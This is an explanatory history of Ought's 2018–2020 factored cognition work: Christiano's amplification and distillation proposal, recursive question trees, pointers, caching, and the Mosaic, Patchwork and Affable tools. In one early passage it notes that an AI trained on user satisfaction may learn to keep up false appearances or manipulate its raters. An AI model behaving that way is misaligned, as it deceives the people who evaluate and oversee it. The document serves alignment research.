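# Ought's experiments with people answering questions in small pieces, 2018–2020

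## Factored cognition and why Ought tested it on people

Between 2018 and early 2020 Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco, ran experiments in which groups of people worked on a question under rules that let each person see only a fragment of it, too little to answer it alone. In late 2018 small groups worked through reading passages from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with each person handling one piece at a time. In 2019 a person who could read at most 650 characters of a music review had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about it.

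Ought wanted to know whether complex thinking can be divided into small, mostly independent pieces, each done by someone who does not see the whole. It called this question *factored cognition*. Ought studied it because a proposal for training AI systems safely works only if thinking can be divided this way. The experiments used people and hardly any AI because the AI systems of the time could not yet reason well enough.

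Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to find ways of using machine learning to help people deliberate. Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that runs on language models. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000 to Ought in May 2018 (*Ought — General Support (2018)*), alongside a separate grant from Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who had devised the training proposal. Christiano also sat on Ought's board, and Open Philanthropy gave his excitement about the plan as one reason for its grant. Because Christiano was funding and endorsing a test of his own proposal, the early enthusiasm for Ought is poor evidence that the idea would work.

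Ought was small. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) reported that three contractors, Ozzie Gooen, Andrew Schreiber and Ben Weinstein-Raun, had built its first software, and that it had so far run only informal trials with one user at a time. Ben Goldhaber began running its programming experiments later that year. In 2019 William Saunders came to lead the machine learning projects, and Jungwon Byun, as chief operating officer, took over running the experiments.

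### A hundred copies with fifteen minutes each

Ought explained the idea with a thought experiment on its project page, *Factored Cognition*. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations. But 15 minutes is too short for someone new to the physics to learn what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like. Ought then imagined giving this person 100 assistants who are copies of them, each also limited to 15 minutes. The copies run so fast that the person gets an answer as soon as they delegate a task. Ought called this a one-step amplification. In the next step, every copy gets 100 copies of its own to delegate to, and so on.

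One step gives 101 stints of 15 minutes, or about 25 hours of thought. Two steps give 10,101 stints and about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and three steps give over a century. Yet each person in the tree has at most 15 minutes and remembers nothing from any other stint. A physicist who spends a year on a problem builds up intuitions that she might not be able to write down for a colleague. It is far from obvious that people working in 15-minute fragments can match what she does in that year, even with the same total hours.

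Ought wanted to divide work into pieces that need almost no context. Someone helping with a hard physics problem might not know that the problem was about physics. Ordinary organisations also divide up work, but their members usually know what the project is for and stay on it for months.

### Amplification and distillation

The thought experiment comes from Christiano's work on amplification, which Ought reviewed in March 2018 in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A learning system needs some signal of how well it is doing, and Christiano started from the difficulty of supplying one. A program can supply the signal for Go, and a person can supply it for labelling pictures. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks for which neither can, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of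 a large computer network. No single person can perform these tasks or tell whether a machine has performed them well. Developers then tend to use a measurable substitute, such as users' satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the people who give the ratings.

The proposal builds a signal out of easier questions. Call the human H and the AI system X. Given a question, H thinks of a useful subquestion, gets an answer to it from X, thinks of another, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues call the group made up of H and several copies of X the amplified system, Amplify(H, X). In the other half of the procedure, *distillation*, X trains on the group's answers until it can give similar ones alone and quickly, without the subquestions.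 The improved X then goes back to assisting H:

X(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, X(t)))

At the start, X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can answer without help. Once X has learned those answers, H can answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones for X. X then learns these new answers too, and can answer a wider range of questions after each round.

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra compared Christiano's scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to suggest moves and a slow search, which relies on the network, to find better ones. Training then improves the network's ability to predict the moves the search would choose. AlphaGo Zero has a fixed search algorithm and a clear definition of winning, both of which Christiano's scheme has to replace with a person's way of splitting questions and combining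 answers.

Distillation limits the work needed to produce training data. If H can call on two copies of X, X begins useless, and every round of distillation is perfect, then X does the work of one person after one round, three people after two rounds, and 2ⁿ − 1 people after n rounds, which passes a million at n = 20. The group that produces the training data still has only three members, H and the two copies of X. Real distillation is imperfect, and in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, X was always less accurate than the group it imitated. Accuracy fell a little further with each level of depth, because one hard answer depends on several easier ones being right.

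In *Factored Cognition*, a talk from May 2018, Stuhlmüller explained the appeal of this approach for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If people endorse every step of the reasoning, a bad outcome can arise only from a series of steps that each looked acceptable to somebody. He thought this was far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than training on results alone. The argument has a gap, because the steps that people endorsed belong to the tree, and distillation discards the tree. The network that remains may reach its answers in a quite different way. In corrections he added to the talk in December 2018, Stuhlmüller wrote that he had confused supervising a system's steps with training it on a tree's final answers, and that developers might need to look inside the network to verify that it was a faithful copy.

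The proposal also requires that thinking can be divided. Christiano and colleagues named as their key assumption that a human coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy. This assumption is modest in some respects. Ten copies that do only 10% better than one still give X something to learn from, they can work one after another, and the human doesn't have to manage rivalries between them. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, some copies could estimate costs while others looked at waiting times or at which groups of passengers each design would serve badly, and the human would weigh their findings. But if splitting a question stops helping beyond some level of difficulty, the group does no better than X alone, so X has nothing further to learn from it and training stalls, however much computing power the developers add. To build a system that could handle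 harder questions, developers would have to go back to measurable stand-ins.

Cotra wrote that the most ambitious version would have three requirements. First, at least some people must be generally capable enough that, given unlimited time, memory and assistants as clever as themselves, they could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve. Second, delegation must preserve alignment. Third, distillation must preserve it too. She wrote that Ought was gathering evidence on the first two, which concern delegation.

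OpenAI's own experiments could not supply that evidence. Christiano and colleagues trained X on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in the role of the human. In one task, X had to predict where an item ends up after k applications of a fixed reshuffling of 64 items. The program split this into two questions, where the item is after k/2 applications and where it ends up after k/2 more. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers, and needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program for each. So the training loop works when somebody has a good way to divide the question. The experiments did not show whether people can divide interesting real questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. When Christiano and Amodei announced the work for OpenAI, they expected later versions to include feedback from humans.

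In his corrections of December 2018, Stuhlmüller wrote that he should have been more precise about the term factored cognition. It refers to the research question of whether and how people can break complex cognitive tasks into relatively small, meaningful pieces, and is not an approach to alignment on its own. Anyone who found that people can do this would still need a method for using it to train aligned systems. The finding would also be useful to people with no interest in alignment, for instance in tools for delegating work to other people.

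### People in the place of machines

Ought explained in its October 2019 progress update that it used human participants because machine learning systems were not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning. Stuhlmüller had made a similar point about distillation in May 2018, judging that rich subject matter would need techniques substantially better than the state of the art. Ought had encountered the difficulty in a side project with researchers at Oxford. It asked participants how likely various political statements and numerical estimates were to be true, gave them more time to think on each round, and tried to predict the slow judgements by machine, mostly from the quick ones. The project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time and, by Ought's own account, yielded little. Two team members who tried to make the predictions by hand did about as well as a simple model, so the data may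 have been as much at fault as the algorithms.

People could fill every position in the scheme. A participant in the middle of one of Ought's trees plays H towards those who answer her subquestions and X towards the person who asked hers. Records of participants' work could also serve as training data later. At EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in June 2019, Stuhlmüller gave another reason to expect lessons from people to carry over to machines. Human experts and trained machines pose the same incentive problem if one assumes only that each tries to maximise whatever score it receives. He did not think this assumption would be enough in the end. Participants also differ in skill and knowledge, whereas copies of a model do not, so an experiment might fail because of one weak participant rather than because the thinking was divided.

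One reader of the May 2018 talk asked why anybody should split up a question that one person can answer whole, if training then keeps only the question and the final answer. The reader was right that, for such questions, a few experts reasoning normally would produce the same data with less trouble. Splitting is worthwhile for questions beyond any one person, but nobody can easily check the answers to those. Ought therefore took questions of ordinary difficulty and made them artificially hard by capping how long participants could work or how much they could read, so that someone without the cap could tell whether the group had answered correctly.

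### Producing answers and judging them

Ought used a small task to show the difference between two jobs that a group can divide up. In *factored generation*, a participant gets the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and has to return a list. She could cut the sentence in two, pass the halves to other people and combine their lists. In *factored evaluation*, the answers already exist, and the participant has to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the same question. She could ask one person whether "dog" occurs in the sentence and another whether it is a noun there, without compiling a list.

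Christiano's scheme can use either job to train X, which can imitate the answers the group produces or learn from a reward based on the group's judgments of answers. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need a reward. Ought began with generating answers and moved to evaluating them in March 2019, partly because the trees had grown too large to finish.

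### The two questions of May 2018

In his talk, Stuhlmüller asked whether many short pieces of work can match what one person achieves over a long time, for essentially all important tasks. If so, he asked, will larger and larger trees of these pieces surpass that and outperform every other systematic way of solving problems?

Experimenters can approach the question about a single person directly, by giving a group a task that one person is known to manage. The question about larger trees is much harder to test with volunteers, because the trees would need more people than anyone could recruit and nobody could check the answers. Christiano's proposal needs good results on both questions, because a system that only matched a patient human would soon fall behind systems that other developers had trained by less careful methods.

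The formal set-up does not rule out success, because workers who can pass one another questions, and labels that stand for pieces of data, can together carry out any algorithm. If a group fails, it is because its members could not come up with the right procedure in short stints. Stuhlmüller therefore wanted problems that would strain this ability. He suggested puzzles that people give up on at night and solve in the shower the next morning, political claims that a fact-checker weighs by a feel for the evidence that is hard to put into words, and personal questions, such as where to go on holiday, that take some back-and-forth with the person asking.

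The examples Stuhlmüller worked through in the talk were simpler, such as multiplication and rough numerical estimates, and he later admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" here. Splitting an estimate into its factors is fairly easy. To get far beyond what the people involved could do themselves, they would have to set out general procedures for learning and for reasoning with new concepts, which he thought harder to get right. The case that troubled him most in May 2018 was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has built up habits and concepts by solving dozens of easier exercises, but a worker with 15 minutes has none of them. He said it was not entirely clear to him how to replace that slow learning. He proposed to start by having workers turn the relevant pages into explicit statements of what each term and proposition means, so that later workers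 could ask whether one proposition implied another without having read the book.

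## The design for dividing a question among many workers, early 2018

Two months before Stuhlmüller's talk, Ought published its taxonomy, which reviews ways of combining short stints of work to solve a hard task. It begins with a single worker and adds one feature at a time. Most features remove a limit on what the group can do, and most bring a new difficulty.

The worker, called H, is a helpful person with a computer science degree and a terminal. She receives a task as a string of text and has 15 minutes to type an answer. The companion page, Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, assumes for simplicity that H is well motivated, that she leaves after 15 minutes and never returns, and that every other worker has the same background knowledge. These assumptions make it possible to treat H as a function from strings to strings, so the problem becomes designing an algorithm.

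The algorithm, f(x, n), takes a task x, makes at most n calls to H with any amount of ordinary computation in between, and returns a solution. The task might be to work out how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good. A call might ask H to read three sentences and say whether the first two imply the third, or to find one way in which the first step of a plan could go wrong. Ought wanted solutions to keep improving as n grows, so that anyone who cared about a question could get a better answer by paying for more hours.

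### From one call to a tree of calls

The simplest procedure hands the task to one worker and returns whatever she writes:

f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves only what H can solve in 15 minutes, however large n is.

Iteration calls workers one after another. Each sees the task, the number of calls remaining and the previous worker's partial answer. With three calls the procedure is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

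The formula runs from the inside out. The first worker starts from the placeholder "init" with two calls remaining, the second revises her draft, and the third returns the final answer. Ought considered this much more powerful than a single call, because a long chain leaves room for sketching and revising. But workers can pass on what they have figured out only as notes, and each new worker has 15 minutes to both read the notes and add something useful. The notes therefore have to fit into a few pages, even in a chain of a thousand workers.

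Recursion lets each worker call other workers, who can make calls of their own, up to a total of n:

f(x, n) = H(x, H with limit n)

Now the work can branch, and different people can keep track of different parts of a problem too large for one set of notes. If n has no limit, the procedure becomes what Christiano called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Ought kept n finite because it planned to build the system. Ideally, it wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of work would be enough.

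### Multiplying 351 by 5,019

Ought illustrated recursion with the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The worker sees a workspace, which is a screen with the question at the top, an empty body and an empty space for the reply. She asks "What is 300 * 5019?" and another worker, in a workspace with the same layout, answers 1,505,700. The question and its answer appear in the body of the first workspace. She then asks for 50 × 5,019, and a worker who never sees the original question answers 250,950. She needs no help with 1 × 5,019, so she finally asks for the sum of 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019. She gives the answer, 1,761,669, as her reply.

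With human workers, the design has to specify whether the first worker's 15 minutes keep running while she waits for answers. If they do, the whole tree has to finish within her 15 minutes, which defeats the purpose of delegating. If the clock stops, she gets extra time to think. Ought considered making her write a small program in advance to combine the answers, but then nobody could think about the answers when they came back. It preferred to stop the clock and have a different person take over the workspace each time an answer arrived. The root question of the multiplication would then pass through four people, three to ask subquestions and one to reply. Each subquestion would need one more person, for a total of seven calls, though most people could do the calculation on paper in a minute or two. Each new worker also wouldn't know what her predecessor had been thinking, so Ought suggested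 letting workers leave notes in the workspace.

Each workspace has a budget, which Ought counted in calls to H, to keep the tree from growing without end. A worker who asks a subquestion sets the maximum number of calls it may use. The answer comes back with a count of the calls used, and the system deducts only those. Suppose the worker at the root question has 20 calls and allows up to 8 for 300 × 5,019. If the workers below her use 3, she gets the other 5 back and has 17 left for the remaining subquestions. If unused calls were not returned, she would have to guess exactly how hard each subquestion was before anyone had looked at it. The same rule applies at every level, so the whole tree can never use more calls than the root had.

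### Passing on a book without reading it

Without pointers, workers can pass on only what they can type and read. They could not even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could hand the list to the first worker. Pointers remove this limit. When a worker writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", each bracketed part becomes a label, and the recipient sees "What is #1 * #2?" The recipient can open #2 and find 5019, or leave both labels closed and ask somebody else whether #1 is equal to 1.

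The design represents a book as a linked list, in which each item holds a sentence and a pointer to the next item. Ought's example used the opening of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. A worker is asked to summarise the book #1, where #1 is a pointer to the first item. When she opens #1, she sees the first sentence and another pointer, #2, which leads to the second sentence and the pointer after that. After a few sentences, she can pass the next pointer to someone else and ask for a summary of the rest. The book can be any length, though no worker reads more than a fraction of it. A worker can also send back a long essay as a pointer to its parts.

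Nobody can change the data behind a pointer. A worker who wants a different version creates one and gets a new pointer to it. Ought chose this because it keeps a worker's job easy to state: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If a worker could alter data that others in the tree were using, she would have to consider effects on questions she had never seen.

### Any algorithm, once somebody has it

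A group with pointers and either iteration or recursion can run any algorithm a computer can run. Ought's first reason was that its workspaces closely resemble the programming language Scheme, and the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* contains a Scheme interpreter written in Scheme, which the workers could follow. Its second was that the workers could act out a universal Turing machine, an imaginary device that computes by reading and writing symbols on a long tape. Each worker would carry out one step by looking at the symbol in the current cell, consulting a table of rules, replacing the symbol, moving one cell left or right, and handing over to the next worker. If every cell has pointers to both its neighbours, no worker needs to see the rest of the tape.

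Later in 2018 the engineer Derek Elkins checked the claim using the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. According to Ought's *Progress update* (2018) from the end of December, he answered questions about how to evaluate two very small expressions, and a program stored his actions. The stored actions were enough to evaluate every later expression without him, including some that raise numbers to powers and some whose evaluation never finishes.

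Elkins had a known design for such an evaluator to follow, but nobody has one for most hard questions. The workers could act out a Turing machine that proves theorems or diagnoses faulty engines, but only if someone had already written its table of rules, and that person would have done all the difficult thinking. When nobody knows how to answer a question, the workers have to find the procedure themselves, in 15-minute stints, through subquestions like "What are a few different ways we could approach the task #1?"

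Ought tried to state this harder requirement exactly. It considered asking for a single simple f such that, for every task x and every rival method g, some number of calls n makes f(x, n) at least as good as g. It decided that this question was not precise, because a person cannot look at two solutions to a complex task and tell which is better, and because either f or g might have the answers to some tasks built in. It settled for asking informally whether short, mostly context-free tasks can solve any cognitive problem at arbitrarily high quality if enough of them are combined in the right way.

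Ought thought it reasonable to expect the answer to be no. A yes would mean that H and one simple procedure could match whatever institutions and tools humanity might ever develop, and that people could do tasks that now take years to learn without learning them first. Ought kept the goal anyway, because ideas that fell short of it might still lead to systems that improved a good deal with more work.

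### Letting workers correct each other

Recursion puts a heavy burden on each worker. If the person at the top splits the question badly, the answer will be wrong however well everyone else does. A mistake further down can also reach the top if the workers who rely on that result don't notice it. Ought pointed out that a worker can reduce her responsibility by doing very little and passing the rest on, but she still has to judge how much to pass on and say how reliable her result is.

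One remedy is to let workers edit a workspace instead of only adding to it. For the question "How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub?" a workspace might hold the volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimetres, in slot A and a list of five approaches in slot B. A worker can then ask for each approach to be tried and have the results overwrite slot A. This keeps the screen short, but the next worker no longer sees the volume of a dime, which one person doing the whole job would remember. Ought therefore gave up on imitating one person who takes many actions in 15 minutes. Instead, each worker would get the full 15 minutes to make one change to the workspace in front of her.

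Workers can edit a workspace only until somebody sends a reply, which closes it. A *persistent* workspace stays open after the reply. The first reply to "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" might be "I don't know", and successive workers would then improve the notes, the subquestions and the reply. When a reply changes, the system marks the workspace above as stale, meaning that somebody needs to look at it again. When somebody rewords a subquestion, the workspace below becomes stale too. Corrections can spread through the tree this way, so no single worker has to get everything right the first time.

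With persistence, a worker could improve any of the workspaces, so the system needs a way to decide which one to show next. This isn't a problem without persistence, because exactly one workspace is always waiting for somebody to act. Individual workers can't choose because each sees only one workspace. Ought thought that cycling through all the workspaces might be good enough in theory, but that the order could matter a lot for efficiency in practice. By December Ought was considering having the group decide by answering questions like "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?"

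Budgets also become less clear when work never ends. Ought's best guess was to start each subquestion with a small share of the budget and let the workspace above raise it later. Raising the budget would mark the subquestion as stale. A third difficulty was reliability. If each call goes wrong one time in a hundred, and one error spoils the result, a tree of 100 calls succeeds about 37% of the time and a tree of 1,000 calls almost never does. Ought suspected that repeated improvement would help, but had not worked out how.

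### Reasoning about the tree itself

Errors can also arise when every worker acts sensibly, because nobody sees the whole. A command called reflection gives a worker a pointer to the entire tree of questions and answers. She can then ask others how the group has used its budget, or whether anyone has searched through more than a million possibilities. If the pointer also covers the workspaces above hers, she can use it in place of a conversation with the person above her. For example, if she has to give the size of a field and doesn't know which unit that person wants, she can have someone look at why the question arose.

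The people who examine the tree still see only a small piece of it at a time, so examining it may be as hard as the problem the group was already failing to solve. A group that could reason well about large trees could fix its own failures, but it might need those fixes before it could reason that well. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, the plan for what to build, compares how large a tree can grow before it needs reflection with how large a tree has to be to carry out reflection. If the second size is larger, the approach is in trouble. Ought thought only experiments could settle this.

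Meta-execution goes further by also dividing the choice of the next step among workers. Normally H looks at a workspace and decides what to do. Under meta-execution, the system hides that workspace behind a pointer and asks a second tree of workers, "What action should we take in context #1?" Together they can choose an action without any of them reading the whole question in the workspace. A worker who opens #1 might find only that it is a question starting with the word #2 and continuing with the words #3. Opening #2 shows a word starting with the letter #4, and opening #4 shows "R".

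Ought saw two advantages. First, if someone makes a decision without opening most of the pointers, it applies to every case that differs only in the contents of the unopened pointers, so a program could reuse it. Second, if reading a whole text would make a person malfunction, the group might be able to analyse it safely in pieces. The disadvantage is that every ordinary step now needs its own tree. If deciding on a step takes 100 calls, a task of 1,000 steps takes 100,000 calls.

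### What Ought chose to build

Ought set out three stages. The first combined recursion, pointers, edits, persistence and caching, which means storing a worker's action and reusing it when the same screen comes up again. Ought preferred recursion (a tree of workers) to iteration (a chain) because a tree can imitate a chain more easily than the reverse. Any worker in a tree can write up her notes and ask one other person to continue. Pointers were necessary for books and other large data. Ought included edits and persistence because the plan's author had found recursive question-answering difficult without them.

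The second stage would let the system hold a conversation with the person who asked the root question. Ought planned to do this indirectly, by giving the system a pointer to the conversation so far and the task of deciding on the next message. After each reply from the asker, the system would run the task again on the longer conversation. Persistent workspaces make this practical, because only the parts of the tree that depend on the new reply become stale. The third stage was reflection.

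Ought left out follow-up messages, which would have let a worker who had asked for the size of an American football field go back to the same person and ask, "What about a soccer field?" People can't return to exactly the state of mind they were in earlier, let alone do so several times for different questions. A follow-up would therefore go to a new worker who could see the old workspace, and edits already provided much the same thing. Ought also postponed meta-execution until the basic system ran smoothly. It accepted that caching could never fully automate responses in new situations without meta-execution, but expected to lose little by adding it later.

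Ought was not confident in the plan's scheme for budgets and had not decided how to lay out a workspace. It leaned towards free text, which is pleasant for people to work with but harder for a program to imitate than a fixed set of slots.

### Five trial tasks

Ought proposed five kinds of task to test whether such a system worked. Each kind draws on several abilities, but Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* names the one that each kind strains most.

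| Task | Example | What it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about books | "Why didn't Harry kiss Sally?" | Reasoning with more material than one worker can take in |
| Fact checking | "Is it true that [proposition]?" | Reasoning in explicit steps where people usually rely on an overall impression |
| Early exercises from a mathematics textbook | "Show that there are no wffs of length 6." | Using concepts that no worker has time to learn |
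| Cost-benefit analysis | "Which airbnb should I stay at?" | Dealing with a changing world, here the person asking |
| Prioritising to-dos | "What should I work on next?" | Reasoning about how to think, as well as about the subject |

The Airbnb and to-do questions can't be answered well without personal information, so they would have to wait for the second stage. Ought wanted each task to be as small as possible, but rich enough that the answers would visibly improve with a larger budget. Success on all five would make it likely that the system could handle much more complex tasks. New failures might still appear in very large trees, where, for example, some messages might cause the workers who read them to misbehave.

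The textbook example is easier than it looks. A wff, or well-formed formula, is a string of symbols that obeys the grammar of logic. In a common notation, a single letter is a formula of length 1. Negating a formula adds a negation sign and two brackets, and joining two formulas also adds three symbols. A formula of length 6 would have to come from one of length 3, or from one of length 1 and one of length 2. The rules produce no formulas of length 2 or 3, so none has length 6. Someone with a degree in computer science could probably find this proof in 15 minutes with the definition in front of her. An exercise has to come from later in the book to test whether a group can do without learning, and in his May talk Stuhlmüller moved the exercise to the middle of the book.

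### Concepts that take weeks to learn

The other tasks are hard mostly because there is a lot of material, or because people have to put into words what they usually do by feel. Workers can use pointers to divide up a book, and a fact-checker can try to write down her reasons. Learning is different because the useful product is a change in the learner. The textbook student from Stuhlmüller's talk could leave a successor a page of definitions and advice, but the successor would still be a beginner. A pointer lets a worker pass a concept on without understanding it, but it doesn't help her notice that the concept applies.

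In *Capability amplification*, first published in October 2016, Christiano (2019) wrote that the most interesting obstacle for experiments with people was concepts slightly too complicated for any one worker to understand. He thought the usual ways of organising teams mostly don't address it. He imagined workers who have never encountered calculus and have one day each, and who must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. The natural ways of organising this need at least one person who understands the theory, and perhaps nothing one could show a worker in a day would make her understand it. The understanding would then have to be spread over many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano thought this sounded hard and offered no solution.

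He also described a case in which division certainly fails. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function. She hears a string of ones and zeros, one per second, and then says "one" or "zero", and the only way to find the function's value is to ask her. A worker can hear 900 digits in 15 minutes, so a group of workers identical to her can find the value for any string of up to 900 digits. For a string of 901, they can only guess, however many of them there are, though one person with an extra second could answer. The group fails even though it can run every algorithm, because no algorithm computes this function.

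How much this matters depends on what the function contains. If it contains only noise, nobody needs it. Christiano was not very worried about losing facts about human values, because a system could do reasonably well at first with a basic understanding of what people want, such as to stay in control, and learn the rest later. He thought there would be a serious problem if the function helped a system make accurate predictions, because a system without it might be unable to compete. A physicist's trained intuition could be an example, to the extent that she can use it but not describe it.

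Christiano returned to such abilities in *Universality and security amplification*, with an example from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals. Someone who has learned French from many examples may be able to use what she knows only by translating, and so have no way to split the job up. Christiano proposed splitting it up anyway and accepting a worse translation, since no worker would read the whole sentence. After enough rounds of splitting, the workers might know no French and could only suggest looking in a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if the group was still good at using outside sources, including human experts.

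That depends on whether a group of such limited workers can become arbitrarily capable or gets stuck at some level. Christiano imagined workers who can respond only to the billion most common questions. If a group of them doesn't get stuck, a large table of human answers to simple questions, consulted often enough, could produce reasoning of any sophistication. He left open whether the group would get stuck, and thought that finding a small table of this kind would require a better understanding of intelligence than anyone had.

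## The software: Mosaic, Patchwork and Affable, 2018

Between March and July 2018, Ought's contractors wrote two open-source programs based on a plan Ought had just published. Mosaic ran in a web browser and let people build trees of questions. Patchwork ran on the command line, where a user types instructions and reads plain text, and was meant to work out how a later version of Mosaic should handle automation and several users at once. Neither program carried out the whole plan. Mosaic could not store workers' actions and reuse them, and Patchwork did not let workers change a question after asking it.

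### What a user of each program saw

Gooen designed Mosaic and wrote its first version, and Schreiber built it with him. Users typed in a question, added subquestions under it, edited the tree of questions as they went, and used pointers for long texts. In the README file that introduces the code, the developers called Mosaic an alpha version with bugs, missing features and usability issues.

The most serious gap was that Mosaic could not schedule work among several people. In Ought's informal trials up to July, one person filled in every workspace in a tree. She would remember the root question and why she had asked each subquestion, so she could fill in whatever a subquestion left out. A tree that made sense to her might have been useless to workers who each saw only one piece of it.

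Weinstein-Raun wrote Patchwork in Python and released it in May. It followed an earlier command-line program that reproduced parts of Christiano's own code. Patchwork first asks the user for a root question and then shows her one workspace at a time. According to the README for Ought's *Patchwork*, she sees the question, a scratchpad for notes, the subquestions asked so far, and a link to the previous version of the workspace. She has four commands:

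- `ask` sends a subquestion.
- `scratch` replaces the notes on the scratchpad.
- `unlock` opens a pointer.
- `reply` answers the question.

Answers to subquestions arrive as closed pointers. The first answer is labeled `$a1`, and `$w1` points to the workspace that produced it. A user can pass `$a1` on before the answer exists. In the multiplication example from Ought's design, she could ask for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then immediately ask someone to add the two answers and 5,019. She has to wait only if she opens a pointer before its answer is ready, an approach programmers call lazy evaluation.

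Lazy evaluation becomes a problem when a subquestion fails. If nobody can work out the first product, a later worker may receive a question like "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" Ought considered having the program prepare for both success and failure, continue with whichever was more likely, and go back if it had guessed wrong. Computer processors similarly guess which branch of a program they will need next.

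Patchwork also had no budgets, so automated steps could in principle loop for ever, and Weinstein-Raun had to add a check to prevent this. Its support for several users was makeshift. A user who realised she had asked the wrong question had to ask a new one, perhaps with a pointer to the old tree so that others could salvage some of the work. Someone inspecting an old tree couldn't always tell which pointers a worker had opened. That would make mistakes hard to diagnose, because the record could be the same whether the worker had misread a document or never opened it.

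### Reusing what a person did before

Unlike Mosaic, Patchwork had caching. Before showing a workspace to a user, it checked whether anyone had already acted on an identical one. If so, it repeated the stored action instead of asking anybody. This relied on the assumption that a person always does the same thing when she sees the same workspace. But people vary, and if the first person to see a workspace made a mistake, the program would repeat it every time that workspace came up again.

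Identical screens would be rare if every workspace displayed its material in full. Pointers make them much more common, because two workspaces match if they differ only in what lies behind unopened pointers. Ought illustrated this in its taxonomy with the question "What is the length of list #1?" A worker can answer it without reading the list, and the whole method takes six different actions:

1. Ask "Is #1 empty?"
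2. If the answer is no, ask "What is the remainder of list #1?" The answer is #2, a pointer to the list without its first item.
3. Ask "What is the length of list #2?" The answer is #3.
4. Ask "What is 1 + #3?" The answer is #4.
5. Reply with #4.
6. If the answer to the first question was yes, reply with 0.

A list of three items needs four workspaces, one each for the lists of three, two, one and no items. The three non-empty lists take five actions each and the empty list takes two, so people would have to take 17 actions without caching.

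With caching, a person takes the first three actions in the top workspace. The third action opens a new workspace for the shorter list. Labels start again from #1 in each workspace, so this one also reads "What is the length of list #1?", and the program can repeat the three stored actions until it reaches the empty list. Nobody has yet seen a workspace where the answer to "Is #1 empty?" is yes, so a person has to reply with 0. Someone then takes the fourth and fifth actions once, and the program repeats them for the two longer lists. People take six actions in total.

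For a list of n items, people would take 5n + 2 actions without caching and six with it. Without caching, a list of 1,000 items would take 5,002 actions. Once the program has stored all six, the next list takes none, whatever its length or contents. If the question had instead spelled out the items, as in "What is the length of the list milk, eggs, flour?", every shorter list and every new shopping list would have produced a new screen.

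These counts leave out the people who answer the smaller questions. The questions of whether a list is empty and what remains after removing its first item can also become automatic after a few actions, if the items stay behind pointers. Addition is different because someone has to open #3 to add 1 to it. A list of three items requires 1 + 0, 1 + 1 and 1 + 2, and a longer list requires sums that nobody has done yet, unless someone has already taken the program through a general method of addition. Ought described the six actions as only the high-level structure of the algorithm.

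Budgets make matches rarer. If a workspace shows how many calls it has left, the same question produces different screens with 19 calls left and with 18, and the program has to ask a person both times. Ought considered showing the budget only to the nearest power of 10, as Christiano had done in some of his own programs. Another option was to put the budget behind a pointer, so that workers would look at it only when it mattered.

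The stored actions form a small version of the table of human responses that Christiano had imagined. In his May 2018 talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller presented caching as the first step towards automation because it needed no machine learning. The next step would be a program that imitates people on screens it has never encountered. Such a program has to detect when it can't predict what a person would do, and leave those cases to people. Even a fairly low rate of inappropriate actions could be harmful, because each action creates the situation in which the program chooses the next one.

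Stuhlmüller also pointed out that automating most of the actions may not be enough. Some of the methods he had in mind create enormous trees, for example by considering every possible phrase in a paragraph. If a tree has a billion actions and a program takes 90% of them, people still have to take 100 million. To make trees of this size practical, a program would have to replace whole branches at once, as distillation does in Christiano's scheme.

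### Affable and the two lambda terms

In July Ought was looking for an engineer to design its programs. It had at first given some weight to experience with machine learning or web development, but by then it thought a general background in computer science mattered more, ideally including work on interpreters or compilers (programs that run or translate other programs). In November it hired Elkins, who had done research on functional and logic programming. He wrote Affable, the successor to Patchwork, in the programming language Haskell.

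A user of Affable typed commands much as in Patchwork. Ought explained in December that Affable was in effect an interpreter for a simple programming language, with people supplying the code as it was needed. It ran the instructions it had, and when it had none for the current situation, it prompted a person for an action and added that action to its instructions. Affable could export these instructions as reasonably readable Haskell code, so a programmer could see what the program would do in future. It also kept all its data in a database that other software could read, which Ought expected to make it easier to find faults and later build a web version. Affable did not yet support reflection or distillation, and it had no graphical interface for ordinary participants.

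Elkins used Affable for the lambda-calculus test of whether a limited number of human actions could automate any computation. An expression in this minimal language is a variable, a function, or one expression applied to another. He answered the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two expressions:

(λx.x)(λy.y)

(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)

In the first, λx.x returns whatever it receives, which here is λy.y, so the answer is λy.y. The second begins with a function that takes two inputs, one after the other, and returns the first input. It receives λw.w and λz.z, so the answer is λw.w.

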